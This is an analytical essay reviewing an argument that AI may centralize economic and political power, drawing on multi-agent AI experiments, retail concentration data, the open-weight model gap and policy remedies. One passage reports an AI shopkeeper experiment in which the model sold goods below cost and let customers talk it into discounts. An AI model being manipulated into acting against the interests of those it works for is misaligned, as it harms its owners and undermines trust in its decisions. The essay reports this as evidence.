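Teams of agents do better on some long, open-ended problems. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let agents share findings in a common folder while working on unfamiliar puzzles. A communicating team solved as many puzzles as a group of independent agents four times its size. Four agents also built a 1,957-byte image classifier, smaller than the best human solution of 2,461 bytes. Independent agents could still do better when computing power was scarce or progress was hard to measure.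 On long programming tasks, *AutoSwarm* (2026) raised pass rates by 10 to 15 percentage points over baseline agents.

Teams of AI agents can be expensive, however. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 working alone and in teams on a software-building test. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the differences in score was statistically significant.

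These experiments bear less on centralization than the slides imply, because a team of agents can have a single owner and a single boss. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a main agent assigns parts of a research task to fresh copies of the same model and reads only their final reports. The paper describes this as one agent managing its own memory. The arrangement also closely resembles Sloan's General Motors, where details never reached the top. Such a team increases K̄, so its success would strengthen the case for centralization.

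Hayek's problem arises when different parties know different things, but most of these tests give every agent the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that communication can't add information in that case. In one of his experiments, the agents had different evidence, but after debating they still did worse than random guessing among four answers. The experiment used one open-weight model, so stronger models may do better.

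How agents share control also affects how they fail. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams without a central check tend to spread errors more. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that centralized and decentralized teams have different weaknesses, as the theory of computer networks predicts.

### Processing power for everyone

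In the model, only headquarters has a processing limit, so raising that limit, K̄, can only help the center. Goldfarb argues that AI also gives individuals abilities that once required a large organization. He cites a 2025 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge.

His best examples are online platforms. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide small sellers with logistics, payments and analytics, while the sellers run their own businesses. In the model's terms, the sellers keep their assets and get some of the gains from coordination, which is the possibility that Proposition 3 leaves out. The model also rules out managers teaming up without headquarters. That assumption was reasonable when people had to maintain 9,900 links between cafés, but AI agents might maintain them with little effort.

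Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present such companies as a sign of centralization, but Goldfarb thinks they could equally represent "radical decentralization", with individuals competing against corporations. Chatterji and colleagues add that a lone founder would probably face competitors using the same cheap AI.

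Much therefore depends on how widely AI spreads. Goldfarb expects it to spread as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to think otherwise. One test is how far models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

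Other measures are broadly similar. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months. The gap may be wider than it appears on public tests, because *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private data, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

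A delay of a few months in getting access to a model would hardly hurt a café that uses AI to order stock, but it could be decisive in financial trading. Businesses also need more than access. Chatterji and colleagues think large firms may benefit from their computing resources and ties to AI developers, while startups may benefit from having no old procedures to replace. Goldfarb lists cyberattacks, misinformation and advanced weapons among the dangers of wide access.

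The AI company Thinking Machines goes further than Goldfarb and wants many different AIs, each shaped by the people who use it. Its *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026, invokes Hayek and argues that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and tacit. Intelligence is enough in chess and mathematics, where the goal is clear and nothing relevant is hidden, but a shopkeeper rearranging a display has several goals and keeps learning from the results. On this view, a larger K̄ doesn't help much because new knowledge keeps appearing outside the center. The company proposes that organizations train models on their own knowledge and keep adapting them as that knowledge changes.

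Thinking Machines sells tools for this kind of customization, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its proposal could also make local knowledge easier to take from the people who have it. Chatterji and colleagues point out that what a machine has learned is stored in its weights, which anyone with access can copy without explaining or understanding them. If a café manager trains a model on her neighborhood, her knowledge is in a file that can be copied. Thinking Machines wants organizations to own such models, but in a chain of cafés this could mean that the head office owns the manager's model.

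## Evidence of concentration, and the step to political power

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the early evidence as "largely consistent" with their predictions of larger firms, more concentrated industries and less discretion for local managers. But most of it concerns older information technology, and much of it consists of sales figures, which don't show who makes decisions inside a company.

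### Store managers with less to decide

The most direct evidence comes from two retailers. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system at headquarters that used forecasts of customer traffic to send each store instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields told Inc. magazine in 1987 that a store manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

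Walmart began linking its stores to its head office by satellite in the same year, so headquarters could see each product's sales as they happened. In 1991 it launched Retail Link, which generated restocking orders for each store and shared live sales data with suppliers. Category managers at headquarters decided which items each store would carry and how many.

These cases fit the prediction about local managers better than they fit the model behind it. What one cookie shop bakes hardly affects another, so Mrs. Fields probably gained more from standard routines than from coordinating its shops. Walmart's stores did benefit from shared purchasing and distribution. But the model is about who owns the stores, and Walmart's managers were already employees who lost discretion without any change in ownership.

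Two successful chains are also too few to establish how common such changes were. Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied manufacturers in the United States and Europe and found in 2014 that plant managers had more autonomy where software gave them better information, and less where networks made communication easier. They argue that a well-informed manager can solve more problems herself, while easier communication encourages her to pass them to her boss. AI improves both information and communication, so this research doesn't settle whether it will give managers more or less autonomy.

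### How much concentration has risen

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retail firms made less than 15% of the industry's sales in the 1970s and now make more than 40%. Economists call this share the four-firm concentration ratio, or C4.

That increase may be too large, because the published figures for retail come from series that don't match. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses US census data from 1982 to 2012 and averages the ratio over 58 kinds of retailing. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's summary of this research gives a retail ratio of under 15% in 1982 and about 30% in 2012. But Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, in ProMarket, put it at 30% in the 1990s and above 40% in the 2010s. Joining the start of the first series to the end of the second could produce a rise from 15% to 40%. In the first series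 alone, the ratio roughly doubled in thirty years, which is still a large change.

The chapter also reports that C4 across the US private sector has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and cites Autor and colleagues in the same sentence. Their averages suggest a smaller rise in most sectors:

| Sector | Average C4 (%) | Average rise per five years (points) | Rise over 15 years at that pace (points) |
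|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 22.1 | 2.34 | 7.0 |
| Finance | 28.2 | 1.79 | 5.4 |
| Utilities and transportation | 32.7 | 1.14 | 3.4 |
| Manufacturing | 43.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Wholesale | 24.6 | 0.79 | 2.4 |
| Services | 13.6 | 0.75 | 2.3 |

Only retail and finance reach the chapter's range. The pace may have been faster after 1997, but the data end in 2012.

Autor and colleagues also found that the largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average in 1982, but in fewer than nine by 2012. Amazon, which has spread into many industries, is an exception. The overall decline is some evidence against the suggestion that the model's lessons extend to entire economies. If better information processing were leading companies toward planning across the economy, the biggest ones should have been spreading into more industries.

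Some of the chapter's other figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. The ten largest US companies account for about 38% of stock market value, twice their share in 2010, but stock prices reflect expected profits rather than current sales or control over decisions. Private equity's share of US corporate equity grew from about 4% in 2000 to nearly 20% in 2021, according to the chapter, but the report it cites is from 2019.

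The loss of small retailers is better documented. The chapter cites research showing that single-location retailers' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Private-equity firms have sped up similar changes in services such as optometry and car washes by buying small businesses and combining them. Such "add-on" deals rose from 43% of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020.

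National figures can mislead about competition, because shoppers mostly choose among nearby stores. Using census data on the products that every US retail store sold between 1992 and 2012, Smith and Ocampo (2025) found in *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration* that local and national concentration rose in parallel. Research published by the Cato Institute found instead that local concentration fell in industries that account for 77% of employment and 70% of sales, and that the narrower the area measured, the faster it fell.

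This disagreement matters more for prices than for the chapter's argument. If a national chain opens a shop in a town with one independent grocer, shoppers have more choice and local concentration falls, but a distant head office now chooses what some of them can buy. Smith and Ocampo found that chains entering new markets account for most of the rise in national concentration, so retail decisions probably became more centralized, whatever happened to local competition.

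### Whether information technology is the cause

Concentration was rising long before companies had computers. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022) traced it through a century of US data. It rose more in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and more in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. Small family firms' share of retail sales fell from 70% in 1948 to 39% in 1997, according to figures in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018), an earlier version of the chapter's argument. That period began almost four decades before Walmart's satellite network.

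Still, Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose more in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology (IT). *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen, 2017) attributed much of the increase since 1980 to proprietary IT. If the advantage comes from systems that competitors can't buy, AI that any business can rent may increase concentration less.

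*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of the chapter's predictions. It followed about 5,000 US firms and found that those investing more in IT had higher sales and larger market shares. An extra $60 of IT spending per worker was associated with $1 million more in revenue and two more employees per firm.

Successful firms may simply have more money to spend on computers. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the share of workers in each industry who do their jobs sitting down, since industries with more seated workers tend to adopt computers earlier. They conclude that IT caused at least part of the growth. The method works only if those industries weren't growing more concentrated for other reasons.

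Whether the firms became larger depends on the measure. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang's original abstract reported increases in both sales and employment, but the current one reports "smaller and more ambiguous effects on employment". The number of sites a firm owns is closer to what the model describes. A 1% increase in IT spending per worker was associated with only 0.03% more sites. At that rate, doubling the spending would correspond to about 2% more.

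Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain this by arguing that IT lets a company copy the routines of its most efficient site to all the others. CVS, for example, used IT to introduce the same system in 4,000 pharmacies. This supports the claim that technology makes know-how transferable, but the data don't record how much discretion the pharmacists kept.

IT could also have made firms smaller, since it makes buying from outside suppliers easier. Research on US industries published in the 1990s linked investment in IT to a shift toward smaller firms. The later findings may reflect newer technology, or different industries and measures. Either way, IT's effect on firm size hasn't been constant, which makes it harder to use that effect to predict AI's.

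Tougher competition might also explain some of the trend. In Autor and colleagues' model, it moves sales from less productive firms to the most productive ones, which can make an industry more concentrated. They consider barriers to entry and weak antitrust enforcement more worrying explanations. None of these explanations requires decisions to move from local managers to headquarters.

### Evidence from AI itself

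In a 2024 paper, Tania Babina and colleagues used employees' résumés to measure companies' investment in AI. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales and employment, and this growth was mostly among larger firms and in industries that were becoming more concentrated. This supports the predictions about firm size and industry concentration. But the growth came mostly from new products rather than closer central control, and the data are from before ChatGPT.

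Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave the most relevant tests to future research: whether firms that adopt AI centralize their decisions, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated or leave fewer decisions to local managers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model itself chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. That December, Anthropic described a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, in which the business mostly stopped losing money and expanded to other cities. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper, but found that it helped little.

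Today's models are far more capable, so the early blunders are weak evidence of what AI can manage now. The experiment showed that an AI could run a small shop, but a test of centralization would have to compare one AI running a hundred shops with a hundred AIs each running its own.

### How economic power could become political power

Brynjolfsson and Benzell give a simple example of why central control could affect more than efficiency. A wholesaler and a retailer both make an effort that no contract can specify. Each controls essential information, so they split the revenue equally, and both put in too little effort. Each is left with 3/32 after the cost of that effort.

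Suppose AI then gives the wholesaler everything the retailer knows about local demand. The wholesaler can hire the retailer for the ideal amount of work and pay just enough to cover the cost of doing it. The total gain rises by a third, from 3/16 to 1/4, but the wholesaler keeps all of it, and the retailer works harder for no net gain. The chapter's model is mainly about the size of the total gain, but the chapter's political argument depends more on this loss of bargaining power, which Brynjolfsson also warned about in *The Turing Trap*.

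Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how economic concentration could give large firms political influence through lobbying, control over information, and a decline in the education that democracy depends on.

On lobbying, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's 1994 model, in which organized interest groups offer politicians contributions in return for favorable policies. They also cite a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that US policy followed the preferences of economic elites and organized interests more closely than those of average citizens. This work supports the idea that money brings influence, but it doesn't show that the same money brings more influence when fewer firms hold it. A dominant firm can lobby without persuading competitors to share the cost, but a few large firms may want different laws and work against one another.

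The 2026 US elections show how hard it is to predict what political spending will achieve. *AI is already reshaping U.S. politics at every level* (Birnbaum and Allison, 2026) reported that technology billionaires, led by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the campaigns. After the vote, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favoring AI safety had done well. Campaign spending is public and invites opposition, so quiet lobbying over the details of a bill may be more effective.

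Control over information could give AI companies a kind of influence that a café chain doesn't have. People increasingly rely on AI to find, select and summarize news. If a few companies supply these systems, their decisions about what to include could affect what millions of people know about politics.

The chapter's evidence for this comes mostly from social media. On the scale of misinformation, it cites a 2017 study by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow. They estimated that false stories in the 2016 US election would have moved vote shares by only hundredths of a percentage point if each had been as persuasive as one television advertisement. AI may be more persuasive. In a comment reproduced by MIT Political Science, the political scientist Adam Berinsky said his team had found that AI changed attitudes more than traditional advertisements did in controlled conversations. But he added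 that nobody had yet worked out how to reach enough voters this way to decide an election.

These studies are about persuasion, but a company that controls an AI assistant could have political influence without trying to persuade anyone. It could leave out a story or always describe a policy in the same terms. The chapter also warns about floods of AI-generated content, but those don't require concentration, since cheap AI lets anyone produce them. A few powerful companies might even find it easier to filter them out.

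The argument about education is the most speculative. It holds only if AI reduces the rewards for learning, people study less as a result, their civic skills decline, and democracy suffers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the last step with research that links education to participation and democratic stability. They call the effect of AI on civic engagement "an open and important empirical question", although they write in their abstract that centralization can "dampen incentives to invest in human capital".

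Their own model implies the opposite in an important case. When the gains from coordination are large enough for Proposition 1 to apply, central ownership gives managers a stronger incentive to invest, and learning about a neighborhood is an investment in human capital. AI could still discourage people from studying by doing their work for them, but automation would cause that, whoever owned the cafés.

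Other economists have raised similar concerns with different arguments. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. The chapter's model uses his 1977 work on networks. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines whether human-level AI could radically concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, but treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

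Such power is limited partly because rulers and executives need other people to carry out their decisions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that even AI with human-level abilities would make a truly "post-human bureaucracy" possible. If they are right, the center will still depend on officials and employees who can object, delay or refuse.

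### Laws and institutions that could limit centralization

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that the political danger will "depend less on centralization itself than on how power is made accountable". They begin with laws that can keep decisions dispersed even where centralization would be more efficient. Competition authorities can block mergers or break up companies. Privacy rules can prevent a company from pooling data, and portability rules can let customers take their data to a competitor. Licensing laws may continue to require a human pilot or physician. People may also prefer a human judge or therapist.

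These laws would affect the model's two channels unevenly. Merger control can stop private-equity firms from buying up optometrists, but it does little about chains that grow by opening stores, which is how most of the rise in national retail concentration happened. Data portability helps customers switch to a new competitor, but it wouldn't give a café manager back the skills that her employer's AI had learned from her. A licensed pharmacist can still work for a chain that makes almost every decision the license doesn't cover.

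The chapter then lists several institutional designs, explicitly without endorsing them. Citizens' assemblies bring members of the public together to deliberate on important decisions. Data trusts manage information on behalf of the people who provide it, and other proposals would pay people for their data as a form of labor. Social wealth funds and universal dividends would share the profits from AI more widely. Wealth funds redistribute money but don't change who makes decisions, and assemblies can hold a company accountable only if it has to act on their recommendations.

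Data trusts come closest to addressing the loss of bargaining power. A single café manager has little to bargain with if a hundred others can teach the AI much the same things. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, 2025) propose that organizations representing large groups of people negotiate with AI companies over how their information is used and priced. They want governments to clarify or expand exemptions from antitrust law, because sellers who bargain together can look like a cartel. Competition law, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list as a limit on centralization, could therefore also obstruct this remedy.

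Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, favor public alternatives to corporate AI, along with antitrust regulation and human-rights protections. Publicly owned AI would reduce dependence on a few companies, but it could also give the state more information, so it would need independent oversight. Brynjolfsson and Benzell considered weakening the patents and trade secrets that protect data systems. They thought this might encourage small businesses and reduce inequality at the top, but also reduce output and lower the wages of people who work with AI.

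### From the chapter to the newspaper

The New York Times columnist Thomas Edsall brought the argument to a wider audience. In *A.I. Is Coming for Politics*, published on 17 March, Edsall (2026) asked whether AI would let technology companies exercise political power without winning elections. In a passage that the conservative blog Hot Air reproduced in *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning*, he wrote that AI "blasts a gaping hole in Hayek's thesis". He thought this opened the way to a new form of central planning, more likely by corporations and their chief executives than by governments.

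Edsall wrote that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig "showed" how AI upended Hayek's case for markets. That is a stronger claim than the chapter supports, because its model leaves out market prices. Edsall also quotes their claim that AI makes central control "more feasible and more efficient" but omits the qualification that follows, that this applies especially where assets are worth more together.

On politics, Edsall was closer to the chapter. He wrote that the bad outcomes "are not certainties" and depend on decisions by legislators and companies, and on how people respond. Brynjolfsson's emailed comment to him was also conditional, but more urgent in tone than the chapter. "If we stay on the current path, the risk of extreme concentration", he wrote, is "very real", both economically and politically. Hot Air's writer agreed that autocratic governments such as China's and Russia's might use AI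 to control their people, but doubted that Silicon Valley posed the same threat, because its leaders are not like Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping. The writer relies on the character of the people in charge, whereas Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition is that others can hold them to account.
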